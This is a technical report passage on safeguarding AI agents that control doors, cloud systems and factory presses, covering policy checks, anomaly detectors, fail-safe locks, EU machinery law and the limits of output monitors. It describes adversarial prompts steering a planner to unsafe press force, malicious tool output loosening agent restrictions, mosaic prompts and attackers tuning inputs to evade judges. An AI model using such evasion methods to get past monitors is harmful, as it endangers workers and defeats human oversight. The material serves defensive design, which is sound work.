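Sovereign Agentic Loops, He and Yu's design for agents that manage cloud computers, adds a second check. The model has to give a reason for each request, and software compares that reason with the system's own readings. When they tested a prototype, the fixed policy stopped 2,325 of 2,500 unsafe requests. The other 175 broke no rule but came with false reasons, such as an emergency shutdown for high temperature when the temperature was normal. The second check stopped all 175, and all 7,500 legitimate requests ran. He and Yu assembled the requests themselves and simulated the cloud operations, so these perfect results may not hold elsewhere.

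An entrance system could use the same test. If an adversarial prompt led the model to request "open all doors" and give a fire as the reason, the software would check the fire alarm panel and find no alarm. The test wouldn't stop an intruder who gives the name of the ten o'clock visitor, because that appointment is real.

He and Yu's safety guarantee depends on every change going through the checking software. To enforce this, they give only that software the login details needed to make changes, and it issues temporary login details for each approved action. In a building, the lock should likewise accept remote commands only from the policy software. If the visitor system can also use a maintenance app that opens door 2, an attacker can bypass the policy.

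An attacker may also try to change the policy. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, using the example of Progent. Progent restricts which tools an agent may use and can have a language model update the restrictions during a task. They warn that malicious text in a tool's output could lead the model to loosen the restrictions, and recommend that a separate, isolated model evaluate each update. At an entrance, the operator can avoid the problem by not letting the visitor system edit the visitor list. Otherwise an intruder could ask the system to add a last-minute guest, and the policy would then let that person in.

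### What the formal guide proves

Villa and colleagues also try to bring cryptography-style definitions and proofs to access control for AI agents. They start with a predicate that tests whether a result is correct, useful and harmless for a given request and context. At the entrance, opening door 2 for the expected visitor should pass this test, while opening it for an intruder or refusing the visitor should fail.

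They then define two games. The completeness game has no attacker. The developer trains the model, an efficient procedure picks a request and context, and the model produces a result. The system is *p*-complete if, for every such procedure, the result passes the predicate with probability at least *p*.

In the security game, an attacker picks the request. Depending on the version of the game, the attacker may also choose the context, query or inspect the model, or tamper with its training data. The attacker wins if the result fails the predicate, except by trivial means such as training the model on a falsehood and then asking it to repeat it. The measure of security is how much more often the system fails under attack than it might without one:

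advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − *p*)

If the system is 98% complete and an attacker can make it fail 5% of the time, the attacker's advantage is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. An attacker also wins by getting the real visitor turned away, so the definition covers denial of service as well as break-ins.

The main positive result concerns a pair of models, one that proposes a result and another that accepts or rejects it. Villa and colleagues prove that if both are complete and secure for their own parts of the predicate, the pair is complete and secure for the whole. If the two have completeness *p*₁ and *p*₂, then for the pair

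*p* ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

For example, if a proposer is 99% complete and a checker is 98% complete, the pair is at least 97% complete. The pair fails only when at least one part fails, so its failure rate is at most the sum of the two parts' failure rates, 1% + 2% = 3%.

This gives some theoretical support to letting a model propose actions and a policy decide whether to allow them. However, the theorem assumes that each part is secure and doesn't show how to secure it. Villa and colleagues also say that software can't implement the full predicate. For doors, software can implement part of it. It can easily look up whether a badge may open door 2 on weekdays from 8 to 6, but checking that the person holding the badge is its owner takes more than a simple lookup.

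The guide's negative result is that confidentiality of training data conflicts with completeness. Under its strict definition of confidentiality, an attacker chooses two training sets that differ in one example, inspects the trained model, and guesses which set the developer used. The model is confidential if the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most ½ + *ε*, where *ε* is very small.

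The proof uses a model that learns to tell cats from dogs from *n* labelled photos:

1. Reverse the label on one photo. Confidentiality means that the model's answers can hardly change, because otherwise the attacker could tell which label it had learned from. The probability of a given answer can shift by at most 2*ε*.
2. Reverse the remaining labels one at a time. After all *n* changes, the probability has shifted by at most 2*nε*.
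3. Every cat now has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", so a model that learns well should give the opposite answers. If it follows its labels with probability *p*, the chance of calling a cat "cat" must fall from *p* to 1 − *p*.
4. That is a change of 2*p* − 1, which can't exceed 2*nε*. Therefore

*p* ≤ ½ + *nε*

With 1,000 photos and an *ε* of 0.0001, the model can be right at most 60% of the time. With an *ε* of 0.001, the limit is 150%, so it doesn't restrict the model's accuracy. The conflict is therefore serious only when *ε* is much smaller than 1/*n*. Cryptographers normally require values that small, but a building operator might accept a weaker guarantee.

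A better solution is to keep confidential data out of training, which is one of the options Villa and colleagues recommend. Instead of learning the visitor list, the entrance model can send the name a visitor gives to the policy software, which returns "expected" or "not expected". The model then can't read the whole list out over the intercom, though the software should limit how many names each visitor can try.

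### Flags on entry records

A fixed policy accepts a stolen or copied badge as readily as one used by its owner. Entry records sometimes reveal the misuse, because the real owner is usually using a badge too. One sign is the same badge being used at two distant doors within a few minutes. Another is a second entry without an exit in between, which security companies try to prevent with "anti-passback" rules. A third is an entry at an hour when the owner never comes in.

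In an invented example, a company has a main building and a warehouse 1.2 kilometres away, and its staff make 500 trips between them each day. One trip in 1,000 takes less than three minutes, usually by car, and one in 20 takes less than five, because some people cycle. An intruder copies the badge of an employee who is at work from 8:00 to 17:00. The employee uses the real badge six times in those nine hours, always at the main building. The intruder uses the copy once, at the warehouse, at a random time.

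With a three-minute threshold, the system raises a flag only if the intruder's entry is within three minutes of one of the employee's. Six uses give six windows of six minutes, or 36 minutes out of 540, so the chance of a flag is 7%. A five-minute threshold raises the chance to 11%, but it also flags 25 legitimate trips a day.

Checking for a second entry without an exit works much better here. If the employee spends eight of the nine hours inside the main building, any use of the copy at the warehouse during those hours raises a flag. False alarms come from people who follow a colleague out without using their own badges. If the company's 400 employees each leave twice a day and 2% of exits go unrecorded, 16 people a day will still appear to be inside when they next arrive.

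| Rule | Chance of flagging the copied badge | False flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two buildings within three minutes | 7% | One every two days |
| Two buildings within five minutes | 11% | 25 a day |
| Entry while the badge is already inside | 89% | 16 a day |

Raising the time threshold produces 50 times as many false flags and catches few extra intruders, so the company would do better to keep the three-minute rule and reduce unrecorded exits. It also has to synchronize the clocks at the two buildings, since a two-minute error would make a five-minute cycle ride appear to take three.

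Unusual hours are weaker evidence, because people work late, change shifts and catch early flights. The system should compare an entry with both the person's own history and the normal hours for their role. With enough past entries, the operator can use the conformal method to set the threshold. An entry at both an unusual hour and an unusual door deserves more attention than an entry where only one of them is unusual.

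An access control system sometimes flags an intrusion only after the intruder is inside. Suppose an intruder enters at 9:50 using the name of a visitor expected at ten o'clock. When the real visitor arrives at 9:58 and asks to come in, the system flags the request because its records show that someone with that name has entered and not left. If the system turned away whoever triggered the flag, it would refuse the visitor and leave the intruder in the building. The guard should check the identity of the person at the door and look for the one who came in earlier.

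### Locks that open and locks that stay shut

The response allowed after a detector raises a flag depends on the type of lock. A fail-secure lock needs power to open, so it stays locked when the power fails. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it opens when the power fails. "Safe" refers to the safety of the people inside, not the building's contents. The same choice between staying locked and opening arises when the detector crashes, loses its connection or can't decide. The Open Agent Passport denies the request in these cases, which is sensible for payments and for entry to a server room.

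Keeping a fire exit locked during a system failure would be dangerous, because people may need to escape when the power is out, the network is down and nobody is at the desk. If an electric lock can stop someone leaving, it must release when the power fails or the fire alarm sounds, without waiting for a model or policy server. An anomaly detector is especially unsuitable for this decision because a real evacuation, with dozens of people rushing through a door they almost never use, is highly abnormal compared with ordinary entry records.

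Entry and exit can often have different rules. Many doors have a fail-secure lock on the outside and a mechanical handle or push bar on the inside that always works. The operator can then refuse entry without trapping anyone. The table shows a reasonable response to a flag at four kinds of door, but local fire regulations take priority.

| Door | If power or the detector fails | What a flag may do | What it must never do |
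| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staffed entrance (door 2) | Locked from outside, opens from inside | Hold the entry and show the guard the reason | Stop anyone leaving |
| Server room | Locked from outside, opens from inside | Refuse entry until a second person approves | Lock in someone who is already there |
| Fire exit | Opens from inside | Sound an alarm, save the camera footage and call the guard | Delay the door |
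| Corridor door on an escape route, held by a magnet | Unlocked | Alert the guard, or refuse passage if another escape route stays open | Override the fire alarm |

At the company in the example, automatically suspending every flagged badge would lock out 16 employees a day. Showing the guard the badge owner's photograph would take a few seconds and resolve most false flags. Refusing entry before checking is more reasonable at the server room, because far fewer people enter it.

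Fail-safe locks give an attacker another way in, because cutting the power or setting off the fire alarm opens them. Backup batteries help against power cuts, and valuable equipment should be behind an inner door that stays locked from outside. The visitor system should not be able to declare a fire. Steinberg and Gal's robots halted when someone played them false warnings, and a model that could release the building's doors might similarly do so if someone shouted "fire". The alarm panel should release the locks through its own wiring, so that a real fire opens the doors even if the model does nothing.

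## Manufacturing machines

Most factory machines already have a safety system that works without AI. In a robot cell, guards, light curtains (rows of light beams that detect anyone reaching in) and emergency stops protect the operator regardless of what made a press close. A detector on the model's output therefore mostly has to catch problems this system doesn't cover, such as a setting that ruins every bracket the machine makes, and it must not slow the safety system down.

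### What models output in factories

A model can produce four kinds of output for a cell like this. It can advise the operator on when to replace a worn tool, for example, propose a machine setting such as the press force, write a program for the robot arm, or write code for the programmable logic controller (PLC). A PLC is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and turns its outputs on and off in a rapidly repeating cycle.

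*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes where plants use or could use AI. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance sorts these computers and devices with the Purdue Model, which runs from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The example below applies the model to a bracket factory.

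| Level | Example in the factory | Example of AI use | Who acts on the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Press valve, force sensor | Supplies data to models | — |
| 1 | PLC that runs the press | A small predictive model detects anomalies or keeps the machine in a known safe state | The controller, directly |
| 2 | Operator's control screen | A predictive model finds early signs of a fault | The operator |
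| 3 | Production and maintenance records | A predictive model recommends maintenance | An engineer or manager |
| 4 and 5 | Order and design systems | Language models and agents improve business processes | Office staff, or the agent itself |

According to CISA, language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and the models closer to the machines are mostly predictive. A language model that sets the press force directly would therefore be unusual. But a force that a model writes into a work order in the office can still reach the press if an operator copies it or software forwards the order automatically. CISA also expects equipment makers to sell more devices that use AI to engineer and modify machine control.

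Where AI only makes recommendations, staff can review them like any other proposed change to the plant. CISA is more cautious about AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and it advises plants to limit such control unless a person is involved. CISA also warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it, and suggests training them to check its output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. For example, an operator asked to approve a higher press force could look at the last few brackets and the rating stamped on the tool.

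### Following one change of press force

Suppose the planner reads a work order for 200 brackets, and an adversarial prompt in an attached document leads it to output `set_press_force(value = 38, unit = "kN")`, which would raise the press force from 30 to 38 kilonewtons (kN). The press can safely deliver 40 kN, but the tool that shapes these brackets cracks above 35 kN.

The first check is on syntax. Software confirms that the command exists, the value is a number and the unit is one it recognises. This catches a missing unit or a force written out in words, but it would also accept 380 kN because that is well formed.

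A range check based on the machine's 40 kN limit blocks 380 kN but allows 38. A narrower range for each product works much better. If an engineer has approved 28 to 32 kN for this bracket, the software blocks 38 kN immediately. The software has to read that range from the engineer's own records, because an attacker could have written the range in the work order. It should also compare each proposed force with the approved range rather than the current force. A rule that only limits each change to 1 kN would let the planner get from 30 to 38 kN in eight steps.

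Simulation tests the new settings on a software model of the cell. It can detect that 38 kN exceeds the tool's rating, as well as settings that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, the arm may need 0.9 seconds to withdraw at its new speed while the press waits only 0.7 seconds before closing. The speed and the delay could each be within the permitted range. But the simulation uses only the data someone has entered. If the factory replaced the tool with a weaker one last month and nobody updated the record, 38 kN will still pass the simulation.

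CISA recommends testing AI systems on simple test equipment first and then on realistic systems outside production, including real hardware. It notes that virtual controllers speed up testing when physical effects don't need modelling. Tests involving press force do need to model physical effects.

The next check compares sensors whose readings should agree. In a hydraulic press, ignoring friction,

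force = oil pressure × piston area

A piston with an area of 0.002 square metres needs oil at 19 megapascals to deliver 38 kN. If the force sensor reports 38 kN but the oil is at 24 megapascals, the press is probably delivering 48 kN and the force sensor is faulty or has been tampered with. This check needs real readings, so the press has to make at least one stroke, preferably a test stroke that starts at low force. The check doesn't catch the planner's change, because the press is delivering 38 kN and the two readings match.

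The last check is the safety controller, a separate device that reads the guards, light curtain and emergency-stop buttons and can stop the press by itself. It has no information about brackets. It finds the guard closed and nobody in the way, so it lets the press run. The tool cracks and the factory loses some brackets, but the operator behind the guard is unhurt.

| Check | What it catches | What still passes |
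| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | A missing unit | 380 kN |
| Range for the machine | 380 kN | 38 kN |
| Range for this bracket | 38 kN | 31 kN on a batch of metal that needs 29 |
| Simulation | A force above the tool's recorded rating, or a press that closes before the arm has left | Damage that depends on something missing from the record |
| Physical relation | 48 kN when the sensor reports 38 | Any force the press really delivers as commanded |
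| Safety controller | An open guard or a hand in the beam | 200 ruined brackets |

The most useful check here is whether a value falls within the range for this bracket. It needs almost no computing, but an engineer has to set the range for every product. The same applies to milling spindles, where the highest safe speed depends on the cutter, so the software needs reliable information about which cutter is fitted.

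### Code for the controller

Checking code is harder than checking a number, because the code decides what the machine will do in situations that haven't occurred yet. A compiler, the software that translates code for the PLC, catches misspelled names and missing brackets, but it accepts wrong logic. Suppose the press should start only if the operator has pressed the button, the guard is closed and the cell is empty, but the model writes "guard closed or cell empty". When the operator presses the button, the press could then start with the guard open if the cell is empty, or with someone in the cell if the guard is closed.

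| Guard closed | Cell empty | Intended code | Model's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Starts | Starts |
| Yes | No | Stays open | Starts |
| No | Yes | Stays open | Starts |
| No | No | Stays open | Stays open |

An engineer who watched a hundred normal cycles would see no difference, because the guard is closed and the cell is empty every time. Testing all four combinations of guard and cell states exposes both dangerous ones.

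Twenty on/off signals have about a million combinations, which a computer can test quickly. But PLC programs also have timers and memory. Adding 40 on/off memory values gives about 10¹⁸ combinations, too many to test one by one. Model checkers can sometimes prove that a rule holds in all of them without listing each one. The engineer must state the rule, such as the earlier temporal-logic rule that the press may not start until the cell is clear.

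It also helps to compare the new program with the old one, which is much easier than understanding the whole program afresh each time. If someone asked the model to speed up unloading, the change shouldn't touch the condition for starting the press. A reviewer can reject any edit outside the part that the request concerned, even if it looks harmless.

CISA suggests that where AI updates control logic, the operator should add points at which a person can intervene, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. For the press, it would be sensible to load new code only while the machine is stopped and after an engineer has approved the code.

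### Checking the process against physics

The comparison of force and pressure is a simple form of process anomaly detection. The same idea works over time. For example, the level in a tank has to match what flows in and out:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / base area

A coolant tank with a base of 2 square metres gains 20 litres a minute if 60 litres flow in and 40 flow out, so its level should rise by 10 millimetres a minute. If the level sensor shows a rise of only 4 millimetres a minute, 12 litres a minute are unaccounted for. The cause may be a leak, a faulty sensor or a false reading that someone has inserted. This calculation isn't enough to identify which, but all three deserve attention.

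Real sensors are imprecise, so the detector needs a threshold. If it raises an alarm only when the discrepancy in any one minute exceeds 3 millimetres, it will miss a leak of 4 litres a minute, which causes a discrepancy of only 2 millimetres. The tank would lose 240 litres an hour without triggering an alarm.

A cumulative sum catches slower losses. The detector keeps a running total *S*. Every minute it adds the discrepancy *d*, subtracts a small allowance for normal error, and resets the total to zero if it would be negative. With an allowance of 1 millimetre,

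*S* (new) = max(0, *S* (old) + *d* − 1)

Suppose the alarm goes off when *S* exceeds 5. These are the results for three sizes of leak, leaving out sensor noise.

| Leak | Discrepancy per minute | Single-minute alarm | Cumulative alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 litres a minute | 6 mm | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes |
| 4 litres a minute | 2 mm | Never | After 6 minutes |
| 2 litres a minute | 1 mm | Never | Never |

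The two alarms work well together, since the first is faster for large leaks and the second catches smaller ones. But an attacker who knows the allowance can stay within it indefinitely. In the last row, the tank loses 120 litres an hour without an alarm. Lowering the allowance would reduce the loss that goes undetected, but below some point ordinary sensor error would set off the alarm. The accuracy of the flow meters therefore limits how small a leak the detector can find.

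An attacker who can falsify all three readings doesn't need to work slowly, because false values that agree with one another satisfy the equation. A uniform shift got past Jiang's robot monitors in a similar way. A separate float switch wired to the safety controller would still detect that the tank was about to overflow.

An attacker who can only send the planner an adversarial prompt usually can't falsify sensor readings, but may not need to. If the manipulated planner opens the inlet valve until 100 litres a minute flow in, the tank's level rises by 30 millimetres a minute, as the equation predicts. The detector therefore raises no alarm until the tank overflows, when the level stops rising although the inflow continues. To prevent the overflow, the plant needs a fixed upper limit on the level.

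CISA recommends safe operating bounds for each device, and says that as a plant's processes mature, its thresholds can move from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection. Anomaly detection finds faults that fixed limits miss, such as a leak from a half-full tank. Fixed limits are still worth keeping because they can catch a harmful command that the machine carries out correctly.

False alarms are as much of a problem here as at the entrance. A detector that checks the tank every minute makes 1,440 checks a day, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate means one or two false alarms a day from one tank. CISA lists unnecessary downtime and distracted operators among the risks of AI in plants.

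### Why the safety controller has to be independent

CISA concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Its main reason is reliability, since a model may invent something plausible but false. Kim and colleagues add that training a model to behave safely may improve its typical behaviour but puts no barrier between a bad decision and the movement that follows.

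An outside judge model provides a barrier, but Kim and colleagues note that judges based on language models can also hallucinate or fall to manipulation. If the safety controller relied on such a judge, it would inherit those weaknesses. Suppose the judge misses one dangerous closing in 100 and the light curtain and safety controller miss one in 100,000. If the two fail independently, both miss the same closing once in ten million times. If the safety controller stops the press only when the judge reports a person in the way, at least one dangerous closing in 100 gets through. (These rates are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values.)

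The judge can still be useful if it can only make the machine more cautious:

- The press may start only if the safety controller and the judge both allow it.
- The press must stop if either of them demands it.

Under these rules, an attacker who fools the judge can keep it from adding protection but can't make it remove any. The judge can still cause needless stops, and an attacker might provoke them on purpose, as Steinberg and Gal did with false warnings to household robots.

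The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* sets safety requirements for machinery. Stop controls must take priority over start controls, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command. A frequently opened guard must keep dangerous parts from starting until it is closed, and must stop them if it opens. If someone could reach the moving parts before they come to rest, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed. If a component of such a guard fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start.

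The regulation also normally requires a person to restart the machine after any stop, using a control provided for that purpose. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Releasing an emergency-stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. The planner therefore shouldn't have a function that resets the safety controller.

The planner also should not be able to change the safety controller's settings. Under European Union rules, the manufacturer sets the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may make changes that could lead to a hazard. Many light curtains have a muting function, which ignores the beams for a moment while material passes through. A planner told to run "a bit faster than yesterday" could save time by lengthening that moment, and an operator's hand could then pass through undetected.

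### How much distance a delay costs

A light curtain has to stand far enough from the press for the machine to stop before a person reaches it. The international standard ISO 13855 gives the method for calculating this distance. In simplified form,

distance = approach speed × total stopping time + allowance for reaching through the beams

The standard assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. The total stopping time runs from the moment the person breaks the beam until the dangerous movement ends. If the light curtain needs 0.03 seconds, the safety controller 0.02 and the press 0.35, the total is 0.40 seconds. The curtain must then stand at least 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 metres away, plus the allowance.

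If the stop signal must first pass through a judge that takes 0.5 seconds, the total time rises to 0.90 seconds and the distance increases by 0.8 metres to 1.44 metres. If the curtain is already fixed at the shorter distance, someone who walks in could reach the press half a second before it stops.

The next table does the same calculation for checks described earlier.

| Check | Delay | Extra distance |
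| --- | --- | --- |
| logpZO anomaly score | 0.03 to 0.04 s | 5 to 6 cm |
| Open Agent Passport policy check | 0.053 s | 8 cm |
| EMBGuard | 0.5 to 0.7 s | 0.8 to 1.1 m |
| MADRA debate | 10 to 15 s | 16 to 24 m |

Even the small figures are too favourable because they are typical times, and the distance has to be large enough for the slowest response. A check that usually takes 0.05 seconds might take two seconds when the network is busy. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment, and that connecting control systems to the cloud can add delay.

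The same delay hardly matters outside the stopping path. A judge that reviews the settings once before an order of 200 brackets adds half a second to the whole job, and even a 15-second debate would be acceptable. Reviewing every cycle before the press closed would add 100 seconds. The light curtain could stay where it was in all these cases, because its signal would go straight to the safety controller.

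### When an immediate stop is dangerous

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Power to the actuators is cut immediately | Cutting power to the press valve so that the press can't close |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power is cut | Slowing the robot arm before switching off its motors |
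| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | Holding the arm still while an operator checks a bracket |

A Category 0 stop, which cuts all power immediately, can create a new danger. If a robot is holding a stack of brackets with an electromagnet, it drops them. A heavy spindle may coast for 40 seconds without power, when its motor could have braked it in three. If a press has caught someone's hand, stopping it in place leaves the hand trapped.

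A European Union regulation requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and to trigger protective movements where necessary, such as opening a press. No part of the machine, and nothing it is holding, may fall or fly out. The regulation doesn't require an emergency stop on a machine where it wouldn't lessen the risk. Emergency stops are only a backup to other protection, so a factory can't substitute one for a guard.

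Engineers should choose the stop category in advance, as with any safe state, because a manipulated planner could pick the wrong one. The choices for the robot cell might look like this, subject to the manufacturer's risk assessment.

| Signal | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Someone breaks the light curtain | The safety controller stops the press with category 0 and the arm with category 1 |
| Someone presses the emergency stop | The same, and the cell stays stopped until a person resets and restarts it |
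| Force and oil pressure disagree | The press opens, the arm withdraws, and both stop with category 1 |
| The judge rejects a new setting | The cell keeps the approved setting and an engineer reviews the proposal |
| A detector flags odd behaviour with nobody in danger | The arm moves to a marked resting position and holds there with category 2 |

The last two responses are mild because judges and anomaly detectors raise many false alarms, and stopping the cell abruptly for each one would wear out the machine.

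### Guidance and law

CISA and its partners, which include agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, published their guidance on 3 December 2025. They wrote it for owners of critical infrastructure and made it voluntary. Besides the recommendations above, it advises plants to:

- return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's output falls below set thresholds for performance or safety
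- send data out of the control network to the AI, instead of giving the AI permanent access to that network
- log the AI's decisions under an identity that differs from those of users and other machines
- ask equipment makers for a way to disable AI features.

The advice is also sensible for a bracket factory. Sending data only outwards from the press is especially useful against adversarial prompts, because a model that can't send commands to the press can't change its force, even if it receives such a prompt. The guidance includes no measurements of how many attacks these steps stop.

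The European Union's machinery regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it. The regulation doesn't mention adversarial prompts, but a manufacturer that lets a language model control a press would now struggle to argue that they are unforeseeable. Machines must also record interventions in their software and configuration. Logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must cover five years, which would help an investigator find out when a model's code reached the controller.

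According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. The requirement would cover a judge model that kept learning and decided when to stop the press. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that no longer learns after installation, because the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving".

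Adding a model to an existing cell can also have legal consequences. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and therefore requires certain new protective measures. If a planner drove the arm so fast that the cell needed another light curtain connected to a modified safety controller, the change would seem to qualify, but choosing a different force within the manufacturer's range would not.

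The EU's separate AI Act would have added duties for high-risk AI in machinery, but under a 2026 amendment, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the amendment in June, and it entered into force on 27 July. KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, describes the change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late proposal that long remained contentious.

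Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves manufacturers without equivalent AI-specific duties until 2028. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. The criticism is fair, but the gap is narrower than it sounds because the machinery regulation's general rules on control systems and guards will still apply from January 2027. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for other products with built-in AI until 2 August 2028, so machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules. EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation that follows European policy on occupational risks, likewise says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

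According to Mondaq, the amendment also clarifies that AI used only for purposes such as optimising performance or controlling quality isn't a safety component, but AI whose failure could endanger health and safety is. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep the safety controller independent. The planner is probably a safety component if the operator's safety depends on it choosing correctly. If guards and a light curtain protect the operator whatever force the planner sets, a planner failure damages only brackets and tools.

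The main international standard for robot arms is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete cell, including the machines around the robot. The division matters when a factory adds a language model, because a robot that met the standard when it left the manufacturer can still become part of an unsafe cell.

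## What checking outputs cannot catch

Stronger judge models and better-written rules would prevent many of the misses described so far, but others would probably remain, for four reasons. The detector may lack the information needed to recognize an action as harmful, individually harmless steps may add up to harm, attackers may adapt to the detector, and some kinds of filtering may be impossible in principle.

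### Facts that never reach the detector

Pouring boiling water takes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, as Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue*. A detector that reads only the movement can't tell the two apart. The general argument has three premises:

1. Whether an action is harmful depends on some fact, such as where the child's hand is.
2. Nothing the detector reads changes with that fact.
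3. The detector is equally likely to flag two cases if its inputs are identical.

It follows that the detector flags the harmful and harmless versions equally often. If it flags a share *q* of both, it misses 1 − *q* of the harmful ones and wrongly stops *q* of the harmless ones, so

miss rate + false positive rate = 1

Changing the threshold only trades missed detections for false alarms, or the reverse. A more capable model doesn't help either, because the entrance system's "grant" output looks the same for a visitor and an intruder.

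Supplying the missing fact can help. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, strong models accurately recognised unsafe actions when they had a detailed description of the surroundings. But the benchmark doesn't test perception, so the models didn't have to find the hazard in a camera image.

Even complete physical information may not be enough to detect every harm. *LEASH* (2026) describes robot tests in which software reads the simulator's exact state and checks for events such as an object touching a person. A person still reviews every run and decides whether it was harmful, using the software's result only as a reference, because the developers can't define every hazard in advance.

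Intentions are the hardest facts to give an output checker. Karne and Balaji added harmful reasons to ordinary kitchen tasks and tested whether three text classifiers detected the harm. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts. The table shows the share of harmful instructions that each classifier flagged.

| | Harm implied | Harm stated as a fact | Harm announced outright |
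| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 33% | 92% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| Human annotators | 82% | 96% | 100% |

New classifier thresholds based on harmless robot instructions helped only a little. At false positive rates of 1% to 3%, the robot still completed 50% to 90% of the tasks with implied harm without being flagged. Most of the classifiers had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to bring that share below half.

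People could see the harm in most of these instructions, so better classifiers should be able to catch more of it. But a user can leave out the reason for an instruction, and "Put the cream cheese in the bowl" shows no sign of a plan to make the dog sick. Karne and Balaji warn that a judge with a view of the scene may also miss such harm, because the scene may not show who will be affected. They suggest that guards reason about the consequences of an action. That would help with the boiling water if the hand is in view, but it wouldn't reveal a plan the user has kept private.

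The argument holds for any fixed set of inputs. An operator with this problem should buy another sensor or a badge reader before buying a larger judge model. No sensor detects intentions, so the operator also has to limit what the machine can do for anyone who asks.

### Harmless steps that add up

A detector that judges each action separately will approve a harmful plan if every step is harmless. It might seem that the operator could list the dangerous sequences instead, but there are too many. The robot in Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 17 skills. The number of ten-step sequences is

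17¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹²

A judge that took half a second per sequence would need about 32,000 years to read them all. That figure doesn't account for the choice of object. If the robot could apply each skill to any of 20 objects, it would have 340 possible actions at each step and about 2 × 10²⁵ sequences. Many are impossible, such as those in which the robot puts down a cup it isn't holding, but removing 99.9% of all the sequences would still leave about 2 × 10²².

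Harm usually depends on the state of the world, not on how the robot reached it. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, describe everything relevant in a kitchen. These facts have about a million combinations, so each combination corresponds on average to about two million of the possible ten-step sequences of 17 skills. The software doesn't have to list the combinations. It tests each action against the current state, as with the record that showed the medicine was in the box, so a ten-step plan takes ten tests, however many other plans are possible.

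Tracking the state works when the machine can observe the relevant facts and someone has written a rule or trained a judge to recognise the dangerous state.

A guardrail that relies on a record of the robot's actions works less well over long periods. If the record restarts each morning, it loses whatever the robot did the day before. Hazards can also arise after the robot has finished, as they did in about a third of the unsafe tasks in *CAPSafe*. The guardrail therefore has to check the final state too, and in some cases continue to monitor it.

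Checking each machine's outputs separately can also miss harm that several machines cause together. For example, a cleaning robot at the bracket factory could park in front of the fire exit while the entrance system closes the only other way out for maintenance. Everyone inside would be trapped, even though each command was ordinary and each machine's own record showed nothing wrong.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness in chatbots. A user can request harmless pieces of a malicious program in separate conversations and put them together afterwards, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole program. The paper calls this a mosaic prompt and notes that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole, in which several robots together poison a person by each doing something that seems innocent.

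A chatbot user has to know how to put the pieces together, which Glukhov and colleagues count as a practical limit on the attack. This is less of a limit with machines because their actions combine physically. The two blocked exits, for example, trap people without anyone having to put the pieces together.

The number of possible sequences is a good argument against listing forbidden plans, but not against tracking the state of the world. Tracking solves most of the problem when there is one machine and a short list of facts, but several machines need a shared record and someone responsible for rules that cover all of them.

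### Attackers who aim at the detector

Published defences against adversarial prompts have often failed once attackers targeted the defence itself. This happens because any learned judge makes some mistakes, and an attacker who can try inputs and observe the results can search for them. Tests that reuse older attacks don't include this search, so they tend to overstate how many attacks the judge will catch.

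An attacker has to get past both the model's own refusals and the detector, which works in the detector's favour. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of chatbot guardrails, defines a successful jailbreak as one that does both. Wording that hides the harm from a judge may also be too unclear for the planner to act on.

Suppose 50% of an attacker's prompts mislead the planner and 40% get past the judge. If the two are independent, 20% of the prompts do both. If every prompt that gets past the judge also misleads the planner, 40% do both, and the planner's resistance adds no protection beyond the judge's.

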